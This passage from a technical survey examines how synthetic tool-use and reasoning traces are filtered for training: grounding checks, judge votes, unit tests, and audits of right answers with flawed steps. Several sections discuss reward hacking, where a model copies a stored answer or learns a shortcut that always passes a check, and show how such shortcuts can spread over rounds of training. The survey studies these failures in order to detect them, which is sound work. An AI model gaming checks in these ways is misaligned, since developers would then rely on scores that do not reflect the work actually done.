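A checker could spot the likely error in Trace B without knowing the right answer. The user wrote 118, but the model calls look_up_order(181) before any tool has replied, and 181 appears nowhere earlier in the trace. A program could find this with a text search, so grounding (whether something earlier in the trace supplies each value) may be one of the useful checks that need the least compute.

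Pipelines tend to use a judge model to check whether the values in a tool call are justified, as GEM and COVERT do, because a text search raises too many false alarms. If a user asks about "last Tuesday", for example, the call needs a date that nobody has written out. A text search would flag that date, but a judge can infer that it is justified. COVERT's judge receives the whole trace and also checks whether the tool suits the request and whether the final answer agrees with the tool's output.

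Grounding only shows that a value has a source. Suppose the user had written, "I have orders 118 and 181. Did 118 cost more than £500?" Both numbers are in the conversation, so a text search would accept either. A judge would have to determine which one the question is about.

### Matching a known ending

The final-answer filter compares the end of a trace with a known answer, and this often requires a model's judgment. Xiang and colleagues use a different comparison for each kind of task. For charts, a program applies matching rules. For locating a button on a screen, the answer is right if the click falls inside a given box. For tables and searches in large images, a language model decides whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. For rebuilding a web page, another model scores how closely the result resembles the original, and the trace needs at least 80 points to pass.

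Tasks that change something allow a stricter comparison. In the pipeline that Prabhakar and colleagues built for customer service, the software records the total change to the database as a diff, the kind of list that programmers use to see what differs between two versions of a file. Write $\Delta S(\tau)$ for the change that a trace makes and $\Delta S^*$ for the change that the planned calls make. The researchers keep the trace if

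$$\Delta S(\tau) = \Delta S^*$$

and if the assistant has also given the user the required information.

Target-state matching does not detect mistakes that leave the final state unchanged. The assistant could look up another customer's order, or refund the wrong order and then reverse the refund exactly. It could also break a company rule on the way to the right result. Prabhakar and colleagues turn the company's policies into unit tests (small programs that each check one requirement), but they run these on the planned calls, before the conversation begins. The comparison can also be too strict, because a solution that satisfies the user in a way not anticipated in the plan will produce a different diff.

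Often there is no state to inspect. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, give three reasons: companies hesitate to let language models into systems with sensitive data, some services are expensive to call at scale, and many tools in training data exist only as descriptions. Their substitute is back translation. They generate a sequence of calls $S$ first and then a request to match it. Next, a model gets only the request and the tools, and predicts a new sequence $S'$. They keep the example if

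$$\text{leaves}(S) \setminus \text{leaves}(S') = \emptyset$$

The leaves are the argument values, so the condition requires every value in the original calls to appear in the new ones, which may also contain additional values. For trace B, a new attempt at the question would presumably look up order 118, so the value 181 would have no match and the example would fail.

This is another grounding check, and a fairly strong one, because it tests whether the request leads to those values. But a model that tends to misread order numbers could make the same mistake both times. The check also throws out reasonable calls that a second attempt happens not to reproduce.

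### Unit tests

For tasks that produce a file or a program, developers can write tests for the result. A faulty test does more damage than a faulty trace because it affects every trace it grades. Tan and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into checking tasks before any teacher attempts them. Each task comes with one or more skills (packaged instructions), an evaluator and a reference solution, which must get full marks in a clean workspace. A model then attempts the task once with the skills and once without, to test whether the skills help. Finally, a smaller model tries the task five times. If at least three attempts get full marks, the task is too easy and goes back for revision.

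Comparing one attempt with the skills to one without gives only weak evidence, because a model's results vary between attempts. The comparison also tests the skills only as a set, so if a task comes with three skills, it can't show that all three matter.

A trace enters the training data only if it gets full marks, ends normally, has a well-formed record of its tool calls and contains evidence that the model opened the skills. Tan and colleagues ran each teacher in two harnesses (programs that connect a model to its tools) and obtained a passing trace for 89% of combinations in one and 81% in the other. These figures overstate how often a single attempt passes, because the teacher could retry. If it had three attempts per task, for example, a 47% chance of passing each time would produce the overall rate of 85%.

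Running a reference solution does not expose a lenient test, as with Szot and colleagues' verifiers. An evaluator that only checks that a file exists accepts an empty file as well as the reference solution. *Reward hacking* is passing a check without doing the task, for example by copying an answer left where the model can read it. To find such answers, Tan and colleagues use a program to search everything the solver can read for verbatim copies of the reference answers, then a judge model to look for answers given away in other words.

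### Judge models and repeated votes

A judge model can read a whole trace and, in principle, catch any error in it. Du and colleagues use one after their execution filter. Their student models write blocks of code that call several tools at once and return only the final result. The judge checks whether the answer rests on evidence that the tools returned, whether the model interpreted intermediate results correctly, whether its conclusions stay consistent across blocks, and whether the answer meets every condition in the task. The judge grades each trace several times, and the majority verdict is used. The final dataset has 10,422 traces.

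The value of voting depends on the kind of error. Suppose that the judge is wrong about a particular trace with probability $q$ each time. If it votes $n$ times (an odd number) and the votes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

Taking the majority of five votes reduces a judge's error rate from 20% to about 6%. But on a trace that the judge gets wrong 70% of the time, it raises the error rate to about 84%. Voting reduces random errors, but it won't help much when the judge tends to repeat the same mistake, such as reading 181 as 118.

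A judge is also more likely to miss a teacher's mistakes if both are the same model. It is unclear whether this applies to *HyperTool*, because the teacher, GLM-5.1, filters the traces in the main text, but the judge in the appendix is GPT-4o. The code blocks also make judging harder, because a block could look up an order, add the prices, compare the sum with 500 and return only "True". The judge would then have to find a mistake in the code without seeing the prices.

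Human annotators checked the judge used in *Simulate to Generalize*. They disagreed with 8 of its acceptances and 2 of its rejections, giving 95% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1.) The paper calls this near-perfect and concludes from it that the dataset is high quality.

But only accepted traces enter the dataset, and eight of the ten disagreements are among them. Ten disagreements at 95% agreement imply a sample of 200, and a kappa of 0.90 implies that the judge or the annotators accepted roughly half of it. So about 8% of the accepted traces should have failed by the annotators' standard, which may be tolerable but is worse than the 95% agreement suggests.

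### Whether the tools did any work

A trace can pass all the checks above even though its tool calls contributed nothing to the answer. A strong teacher model may be able to answer without tools and call one only because the prompt says to use them. The student model may then learn to pair right answers with tool calls, without learning to use what the tools return.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, were early to measure whether a call helps. They took ordinary web text and had GPT-J, the model from *STaR*, insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. They kept a call if its result made the next few words easier to predict. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of the text, and let $c_i$ be a call at position $i$ with result $r_i$. The loss on the text that follows, when the model $M$ also sees some additional text $z$, is

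$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p_M(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1})$$

The weights $w$ add up to 1 and shrink to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words right after it. Schick and colleagues compare two quantities:

$$L_i^+ = L_i(c_i, r_i), \qquad L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\varnothing),\; L_i(c_i)\big)$$

$L_i^+$ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the lower of the losses when it sees nothing extra and when it sees the call without the result. The second option matters because the wording of a call can itself be a hint: a question about the length of the Nile makes "kilometres" more likely even if no reply comes back. The call stays if

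$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

where $\tau_f$ is a margin that the researchers set. A margin of 1 means that the result makes the next five tokens about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted (geometric) average. The choice of margin matters a great deal. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 reduced the examples with a Wikipedia search from 207,241 to 13,944, and those with the calculator from 3,680 to 138.

The rule can keep useless calls and reject useful ones. For an advertising line about catching a "fast train to success", the model ran a search that returned a passage about a 1971 hit single called "Fast Train". The passage was irrelevant, but it lowered the loss by 0.92. In another example, the calendar tool returned a date in April just before the words "Easter Egg Hunt". Schick and colleagues count this call as useful, but it lowered the loss by only 0.33. They suggest that some useless calls in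 the data may help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly.

Xiang and colleagues extend the idea from single calls to whole traces, and from predicting words to answering correctly. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, first attempts each question four times without tools, and the researchers drop the question if it succeeds more than twice. The teacher then produces a trace. If its answer is right, the smaller model tries the question four more times, now with the teacher's calls and the tools' replies in view but without the teacher's reasoning or answer. With $\bar{p}_0$ and $\bar{p}_{\text{tool}}$ as its success rates without and with this material, the trace stays if

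$$\bar{p}_{\text{tool}} - \bar{p}_0 \ge \delta$$

The main text of *OpenVisTool* sets $\delta$ at 0.25 and the appendix sets it at 0.1. With either value, the smaller model needs at least one more success than before, because its success rate over four tries can only be a multiple of 0.25.

The smaller model can easily get one more success in four tries by luck. If its true success rate is 25% with or without the calls, it would still do better in the second set of tries on about 36% of the questions that survive the first screening. If its true rate is 50%, this rises to about 51%. The test therefore increases the share of traces with useful calls, but many traces with useless calls can also pass. More tries per question would fix this but would take more computation.

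The procedure started with about 1.3 million candidate questions and ended with 42,048 traces, or about 3%. This percentage is a poor measure of the quality of the teacher's work, because the first screening removes questions merely for being easy.

At this stage, Tan and colleagues have a judge read the trace instead of running an experiment. For each skill, the judge must find that the model consulted the instructions before the action they should guide, that they affected a concrete decision, and that the model applied them correctly. The order matters because a model might write a file first and open the instructions afterwards, which would pass a program that only checks whether it opened them. But reading the instructions first does not prove that they influenced the action, and a judge that sees only one run has to guess whether they did.

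### Order 118 under every check

The table shows which of the three traces each check would keep if used alone, assuming that the shop's known answer is just "yes" and that the judge makes no errors.

| Check | A: right order, right sum | B: wrong order, "yes" | C: right order, wrong sum, "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | passes | passes | passes |
| Runs without error | passes | passes | passes |
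| Arguments grounded | passes | **fails** | passes |
| Known answer | passes | passes | fails |
| Target state alone | passes | passes | passes |
| Unit test for "yes" | passes | passes | fails |
| Judge of the whole trace | passes | fails | fails |
| Calls help a smaller model | passes | probably passes | passes |

Grounding is the first check to catch B, well before the checks that take more compute. It catches B only because 181 appears nowhere in the conversation. If the user had mentioned both orders, B could reach the judge, and a judge that checked only whether the answer is supported by returned evidence might accept it too.

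In the last row, B's lookup counts as useful evidence even though it concerns the wrong order. Without tools, a smaller model has no evidence of whether the order cost more than £500. Given B's call and two prices that total £640, it will probably answer yes, which is correct. The test measures whether the calls move a model toward the known answer, and misleading evidence can do that too. C passes for a good reason, since its lookup was correct and the smaller model is never shown the faulty sum.

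### Overlap with test sets

Developers may have to remove even a flawless trace if its task also appears in a benchmark, because a student trained on it could score well from memory. They commonly search for long runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test questions. This works less well for tool use, where differently worded questions can need the same calls, such as "Did order 118 cost more than £500?" and "Is the total for 118 above 500 pounds?"

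Comparing the calls would expose such pairs. COVERT already compares calls within its own data, converting them to a standard form and removing duplicates so that a pipeline that learns from its own output doesn't keep producing the same few patterns. Developers could run the same comparison against a test set.

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by building a separate benchmark, SkillEval, from skills that do not occur in the training data. But its 100 tasks come from the same pipeline as the training tasks, so the student models may do better on them because they are familiar with its style. Their scores rose by 10 to 19 points on SkillEval and by 3 to 10 on SkillsBench, a public benchmark. The larger gains on SkillEval are consistent with this explanation, but the difference could also arise because SkillsBench is far harder for these models, which scored below 8 points on it before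 training.

Training tasks can also overlap with a benchmark by sharing its environment, which a search for repeated questions will not detect. Prabhakar and colleagues built their tasks on τ-bench and also used it to evaluate their student models. Even if no task appears twice, the student models have trained on the benchmark's tools and company rules, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well they would handle unfamiliar ones.

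## What theory says about selecting on the final answer

Simple algebra gives the exact effect of a final-answer filter on an idealized student that fits its training data perfectly. Real students only approximate this, but the algebra shows what training pushes them toward and which quantities determine how much bad reasoning gets through the filter.

### What the student imitates

Let $p_T(\tau)$ be the probability that the teacher writes trace $\tau$ for a certain task, and let $v(\tau)$ be 1 if the trace passes the check and 0 if it fails. The kept traces then follow the distribution

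$$q(\tau) = \frac{p_T(\tau)\,v(\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau} p_T(\tau)\,v(\tau)$$

where $Z$ is the teacher's pass rate. So $q$ is just the teacher's own distribution, conditioned on passing. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes training on filtered traces as minimizing the cross-entropy between a distribution of this kind and the student's, which is lowest when the two are the same. (This is exact only if the tools always give the same reply to the same call. Otherwise the student can copy the teacher's actions but not its luck with the tools.)

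For any two passing traces, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \frac{p_T(A)}{p_T(B)}$$

If the teacher looks up the right order (trace A) twenty times as often as the wrong one (trace B), the ideal student will do the same. The filter removes trace C but does not make B rarer relative to A. In practice, the student trains on a limited pool of samples and can overfit to them, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes. A false positive in the pool can therefore have a disproportionately large influence.

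### The link to reinforcement learning

Now suppose that the student writes its own traces, as in STaR. Give each trace a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The student's average reward is then its pass rate, $R(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,v(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[\, v(\tau) \sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) \Big]$$

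This is a policy gradient, the basic update in reinforcement learning. The tools' replies drop out because their probabilities don't depend on $\theta$. The gradient for fine-tuning on kept traces is the average of the same sum over passing traces only, which equals $\nabla R(\theta)/Z$. For each task, it points in the same direction as the policy gradient, but tasks whose traces rarely pass get more weight if every task contributes the same number of traces.

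The factor $v(\tau)$ multiplies every step equally, so the wrong lookup in trace B gets the same weight as the correct addition. Reinforcement learning with this reward has the same weakness.

Zelikman and colleagues noted this link for STaR and called their method an approximation, partly because they take several training steps on the same batch. After the first step, the traces no longer come from the current model. Traces written by a separate teacher never come from the current model, so training on them can be described only as imitation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts these methods into one framework, in which ordinary fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1 and rejection sampling weights each example by whether its answer is correct.

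### The share of false positives

Call a trace sound if every step it relies on is right. Let $p$ be the chance that a trace is sound, and $g$ the chance that an unsound trace passes anyway. Assume for now that every sound trace passes. Out of all attempts, a fraction $p$ are sound and pass, and a fraction $(1-p)g$ are unsound and pass. The share of false positives among the kept traces is therefore

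$$f = \frac{(1-p)\,g}{p + (1-p)\,g}$$

The table shows three cases, each with 10,000 attempts.

| Case | $p$ | $g$ | Sound, kept | Unsound, kept | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy task, answer hard to guess | 0.6 | 0.05 | 6,000 | 200 | 3% |
| Hard task, answer hard to guess | 0.05 | 0.05 | 500 | 475 | 49% |
| Easy yes-or-no question | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 25% |

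A low $g$ is not enough to make a dataset clean. The easy and hard tasks in the first two rows have the same check, which passes only one unsound trace in twenty. Few unsound traces get through on the easy task because there are few to begin with. On the hard task, 95% of attempts are unsound, so those that pass can be about as numerous as the sound ones.

Sound traces can also fail, for example when a search engine returns an outdated page. If they pass with probability $\alpha$, the first term in the denominator becomes $p\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the share for the yes-or-no question rises from 25% to 29%.

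$p$ is smaller for longer traces. If each step is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a trace of 20 steps is sound with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36. With $g = 0.05$, the share of false positives is about 1% for 5 steps, 8% for 20 and 51% for 60. These shares are probably too pessimistic for teachers that notice and repair their mistakes, since a repaired mistake doesn't make a trace unsound. $g$ may also fall with length, because an error in a long trace has more chances to make the answer wrong.

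### Trying until something passes

Many recipes give the teacher several attempts at a task and keep only the first that passes, so each task adds at most one trace to the dataset. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, as in the first two rows above.

| Attempts allowed | Easy tasks with a kept trace | Hard tasks with a kept trace | False positives overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
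| 1 | 62% | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 34% | 15% |
| 8 | 100% | 56% | 20% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 26% |

The share within each kind of task stays at 3% and 49%, because the first passing trace follows the same distribution $q$ however many failures came before it. The overall share rises because hard tasks supply a growing part of the data. If the developers kept every passing trace instead, the overall share would stay at 9% for any number of attempts, but hard tasks would supply only about one trace in seven.

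The problem is worse for tasks the teacher can't do at all. With $p = 0$ and $g = 0.05$, 64 attempts produce at least one passing trace 96% of the time, and every passing trace is a false positive. Dropping tasks that rarely pass would remove many of these false positives, but it would also remove the hard tasks from which a student could learn most.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, with the same $p$ and $g$ each time. Error feedback between attempts breaks this assumption and can raise $g$.

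Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make a similar argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about models that retry until their program passes some tests. Retrying can't reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong, so it can't bring a weak model up to the level of a sufficiently strong one. Better tests could expose these wrong programs, but even a perfect test of the final answer would pass a trace that has a right answer and a wrong step.

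### Whether outcomes can replace step labels

In reinforcement learning theory, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares a learner that sees a reward for every step with one that sees only the total reward for each trace. It proves that the second learner needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the data cover enough behaviour. This seems at odds with the algebra so far, which suggests that developers need to know which steps are right.

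Their method fits a function $\hat r(s,a)$ that assigns a reward to each single step, choosing it so that the sums match the observed totals. With $n$ traces of $K$ steps and $N$ candidate functions, the error in predicting the total reward of a new model is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

$$K^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log (N/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \max_{s,\,a} \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

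Here $d(s,a)$ is the chance of reaching state $s$ and taking action $a$ there, either for the new model or in the data. $C$ measures coverage and is small if the data include everything the new model is likely to do.

The fitted $\hat r$ can be too high on one step and too low on another while the total is still right. The proof shows that such errors do little harm at states that many traces share. Suppose traces reach a state in two ways and leave it in two ways, and the data contain all four combinations. If $\hat r$ overrates one beginning but not the other, no adjustment to the endings can make all four totals right. If it overrates both beginnings by the same amount and underrates both endings by that amount, the totals are right, and they stay right for a new model that combines these parts in other proportions. Errors that would distort the new model's total can therefore go undetected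 only around states that are rare in the data, and those states are at most $C$ times as common in the new model's traces. The argument relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the trace got there.

Filtered traces from one teacher fit these conditions poorly, partly because the filter removes the failures. Every kept trace has a total of 1, so a function that gives $1/K$ to each step of a $K$-step trace fits the data perfectly, even though it gives B's wrong lookup the same score as A's right one. The filter has removed the differences between totals that Jia and colleagues' method learns from.

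Tool-use traces also rarely share states. Each state $s_i$ is the whole record so far, so two traces share a state only if they are identical up to that point. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models working token by token, step coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole traces. That coverage can be very poor. If, at each of 20 steps, a new model always makes a choice that the teacher makes half the time, $C$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million. A more compact description of the state, such as the contents of a database, would let traces share some states, provided that it included everything relevant to the rest of the task.

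A single teacher may also never take certain steps, such as comparing the order number in its call with the one in the question. $C$ is then infinite for any model that does. More traces from the same teacher wouldn't help, but traces from a second teacher that behaves differently might.

Even with perfect coverage, the theorem would not show that a trace's steps are sound, because it concerns getting a high total, which it defines as the sum of the step rewards. If a right answer gives a total of 1, then trace B's step rewards must add up to 1, whether or not its steps are sound. The proof provides no way to determine soundness from the answers alone. The result gives good reason to keep and label failed traces, but not to trust the steps of the traces that passed.

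Other work shows how much the comparison depends on the setting. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed two-step problems in which a learner that sees only total rewards needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward. If the learner sees step rewards, the number grows roughly with the square of that complexity. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller advantage for step labels, on the order of $n/\ln n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, or 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. It also reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for 20 steps, though the exact match must be partly luck, since the formula holds only up to a constant factor. This advantage is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows for polynomial factors.

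According to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), any method without step labels can distinguish right steps from wrong ones only by the difference in their outcomes. This difference shrinks to zero as $g$ approaches the pass rate of sound traces. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion, that outcomes carry information about the steps only when the two are tightly coupled. For yes-or-no questions, the coupling is loose.

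### Repeated rounds of training

One round of filtering improves the data. If 60% of the teacher's traces are sound and $g = 0.5$, then 75% of the kept traces are sound. Further rounds, each using the previous round's student as the new teacher, might remove the remaining unsound traces.

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified version of STaR in which each step has $M$ possible results, one of them right, and the model's errors are spread evenly over the others. After each round, the model exactly fits the traces that were kept because their final answers were correct. The paper proves that if the model starts out better than chance at every step, or at all but one, the share of kept traces with wrong steps goes to zero. With two steps, two possible results for each, and a 60% chance of getting each step right, the paper's formulas give shares of 31%, 16%, 4% and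 0.2% in the first four rounds. If the model starts at chance on two or more steps, it never improves.

The proof depends on an assumption that trace B violates. Chang and colleagues assume that different intermediate results always lead to different answers if the remaining steps are right. A trace with an error can therefore pass only if a later error cancels it. Trace B contains a single error and still passes, which can happen in any task with few possible answers. Chang and colleagues also model errors as purely random, whereas a real teacher tends to repeat certain errors.

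Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, need fewer assumptions. They analyse GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at one question and rewards each according to how far it exceeds the group's average. For large groups, the average push is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha - g)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for sound traces}, \qquad \frac{-p\,(\alpha - g)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for unsound ones}$$

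where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning becomes more common as long as it passes more often than unsound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

Wen and colleagues expect the gap $\alpha - g$ to widen during training. But selection also narrows it, because it first removes the unsound traces that fail. Once those are gone from the yes-or-no question above, 75% of the traces are sound, 25% are unsound, and all of them pass. The gap is then zero, so further training on that question no longer favors sound traces over unsound ones. Progress has to come from other questions, where misreading an order number changes the answer.

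Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied the same gap, which they call $J$, for checks that make mistakes. Writing $b$ for the share of bad solutions and $\eta$ for the learning rate, they derive

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

If $J$ is positive, bad solutions die out, and the check's errors affect only how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if $J$ is negative, bad solutions take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of $J$, as predicted.

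The equation treats all bad solutions as equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that 60% of a model's traces are sound and pass 90% of the time, 38% are careless and pass 5% of the time, and 2% use a shortcut that always passes, such as copying a stored answer. $J$ starts at 0.80. If every round multiplies each group by its pass rate, the share of sound traces rises to 96% after two rounds and then declines. By round 33, the shortcut is more common than sound reasoning. Rad and colleagues do allow $J$ to change over time. In this example it eventually falls to −0.10, because the shortcut is the only bad solution left. Measuring $J$ only once, before training, would miss this decline.

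Gupta and Joshi (2026) found the same distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas false positives that a model can learn to trigger may cause a plateau or a collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. The theory is less reliable for other models. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

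A biased check leads to a similar rise and fall in a quite different model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with a verifier that accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to the prediction from the verifier's own parameters $\theta_c$. Filtering reduces random error but pulls the estimate toward $\theta_c$. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimate converges to $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is correct. A slightly biased verifier can therefore help in early rounds and do harm later. Making the verifier stricter without reducing its bias only speeds up the convergence.

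This applies only loosely to traces, because regression has no intermediate steps. The closest counterpart is a judge model that can't detect a certain kind of mistake. A final-answer filter differs because it may be perfectly accurate about answers but provides information about the steps only through their effect on the answer. Many models can satisfy the filter equally well, and which one training produces depends on the teacher's tendencies and the mix of tasks.

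### Why the pass rate doesn't reveal the answer

All of these results depend on $p$ and $g$, which can't be derived from theory. Developers normally know only the pass rate, $p + (1-p)g$, which isn't enough to determine both values. For example, a pass rate of 62% fits $p = 0.6$ and $g = 0.05$, where 3% of the kept traces are false positives, but it fits $p = 0.24$ and $g = 0.5$ equally well, where 61% are.

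Guessing $g$ from the form of the question is risky too, because $g$ can be far from one half even for a yes-or-no question. If 80% of the shop's orders cost more than £500, looking up a random wrong order gives "yes" 80% of the time, so $g$ would be about 0.8 when the right answer is yes and 0.2 when it is no. To estimate $g$ properly, someone has to check the steps of traces that passed.

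## Audits of how often a right answer hides a wrong step

Most researchers who have checked the steps behind right answers worked on mathematics, where answers are known and no tools are needed. The share of right answers they found to contain a wrong step varies widely, partly because some problems are much harder than others and partly because graders disagree about what counts as wrong.

### School mathematics, graded by people

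In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One imitated the human-written solutions that come with the problems. The other followed the STaR loop, starting from five worked examples. Each version wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers picked one at random from those that reached the most common answer.

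The two versions gave wrong answers at similar rates, 22.3% for the imitator and 23.5% for the STaR version. People then read 200 right-answer solutions from each and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. They found a major mistake in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and 19.8% of the STaR version's.

These rates are averages over two raters who often disagreed. They are 4.8% and 7.9% counting only solutions that both raters rejected, and 18.0% and 31.7% counting those that at least one rejected. Both raters rejected only a quarter of the STaR version's solutions that at least one of them rejected. One rejected solution has perfect arithmetic but odd wording (a man "goes out 6 face masks every day") that some readers would accept.

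Final-answer training changed the reasoning much less in a model that had first been trained to imitate people. Answer errors fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, and the rate of flawed reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within the noise. That fits the algebra of filtering, in which the student reproduces the mix of sound and unsound reasoning in the teacher's traces that pass the filter.

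Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores solutions, to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. This is probably because recognizing a bad step in school mathematics is easier than working out the answer internally. The researchers warn that that may not be true in other domains. Using the model to choose among the 96 solutions cut the rate of flawed reasoning to 12.4% for the STaR version and 4.4% for the imitator.

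### Flawed attempts during reinforcement learning

Newer models have the same problem on harder mathematics. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters attempt problems from DAPO-Math, a training set for reinforcement learning. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every attempt with a right answer and flagged a logically invalid step in 20% to 40% of them, depending on the model that wrote them.

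The flawed share was highest on problems that a model rarely solved, as the false-positive formula predicts. But it stayed at around 30% when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for right answers, even though the model's accuracy rose steadily.

In another run, Ding and colleagues counted flawed attempts as failures. The model improved more slowly at first than the one from the ordinary run, but then overtook it. They conclude that flawed attempts help a model that can rarely produce a sound solution, because it has more successes to learn from, but later hold it back by reinforcing unreliable habits. The evidence for the early benefit is fairly thin, since it comes from the learning curves on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems.

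FAPO trains with GRPO and gives a reward of 1 to a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 to a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 to a wrong answer. While wrong attempts at a problem outnumber sound ones, the average reward for the group is below 0, so a flawed right answer scores above average and training makes it more likely. Once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones, the average rises above 0 and training discourages the flawed answer. This switch happens automatically, at a different time for each problem. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 42.4% on AIME 2024, against 38.9% with the ordinary reward, and 53.1% against 51.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

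The researchers also checked 20 right answers per benchmark by hand:

| Benchmark | Ordinary reward, judge | Ordinary reward, people | FAPO, judge | FAPO, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 4 of 20 | 7.1% | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1 of 20 | 1.7% | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 10 of 20 | 42.0% | 7 of 20 |

Twenty answers are too few for a precise rate, but the benchmarks differ widely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are hard to guess. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options each, and about half of the right answers came with flawed reasoning. Even training against flawed reasoning barely changed that share, by the judge's count.

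### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the flaws. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on right answers alone, make four attempts at each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of categories, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the attempts and refined the list.

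| Type | Cases | Share | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | 26% | The model divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero, and it happens not to be |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | 17% | An invalid method gives the right number, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | 16% | The model tests a few cases and declares a rule, which happens to be true |
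| Miracle steps | 21 | 16% | After a confused derivation, the right result appears from nowhere |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | 14% | The model assumes a triangle is equilateral, and in the case that matters it is |
| Irrelevant errors | 15 | 11% | The model gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

Trace B, which looks up the wrong order and still gets the right "yes", is closest to a numerical coincidence. In one of the mathematical examples, a model has to undo a transformation six times. It counts each part of the transformation as a whole one, so it undoes the transformation only twice. Applying this transformation twice changes nothing, so undoing it twice gives the same point as undoing it six times.

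Miracle steps probably have a different cause. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of false positive. This suggests that the model often memorized the answer in its original training and jumps to it when the derivation fails, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

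The paper compared its judge with human annotators, who rejected the reasoning in 152 of the model's 403 right answers, or 38%. With a second model's answers included, the rate was 14% on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, and 53% on OlympiadBench.

That second model was trained with a rubric reward instead of a reward for a right answer. Gemini wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, and a smaller model used it to score the whole solution from 0 to 10. By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more room for harmless slips.

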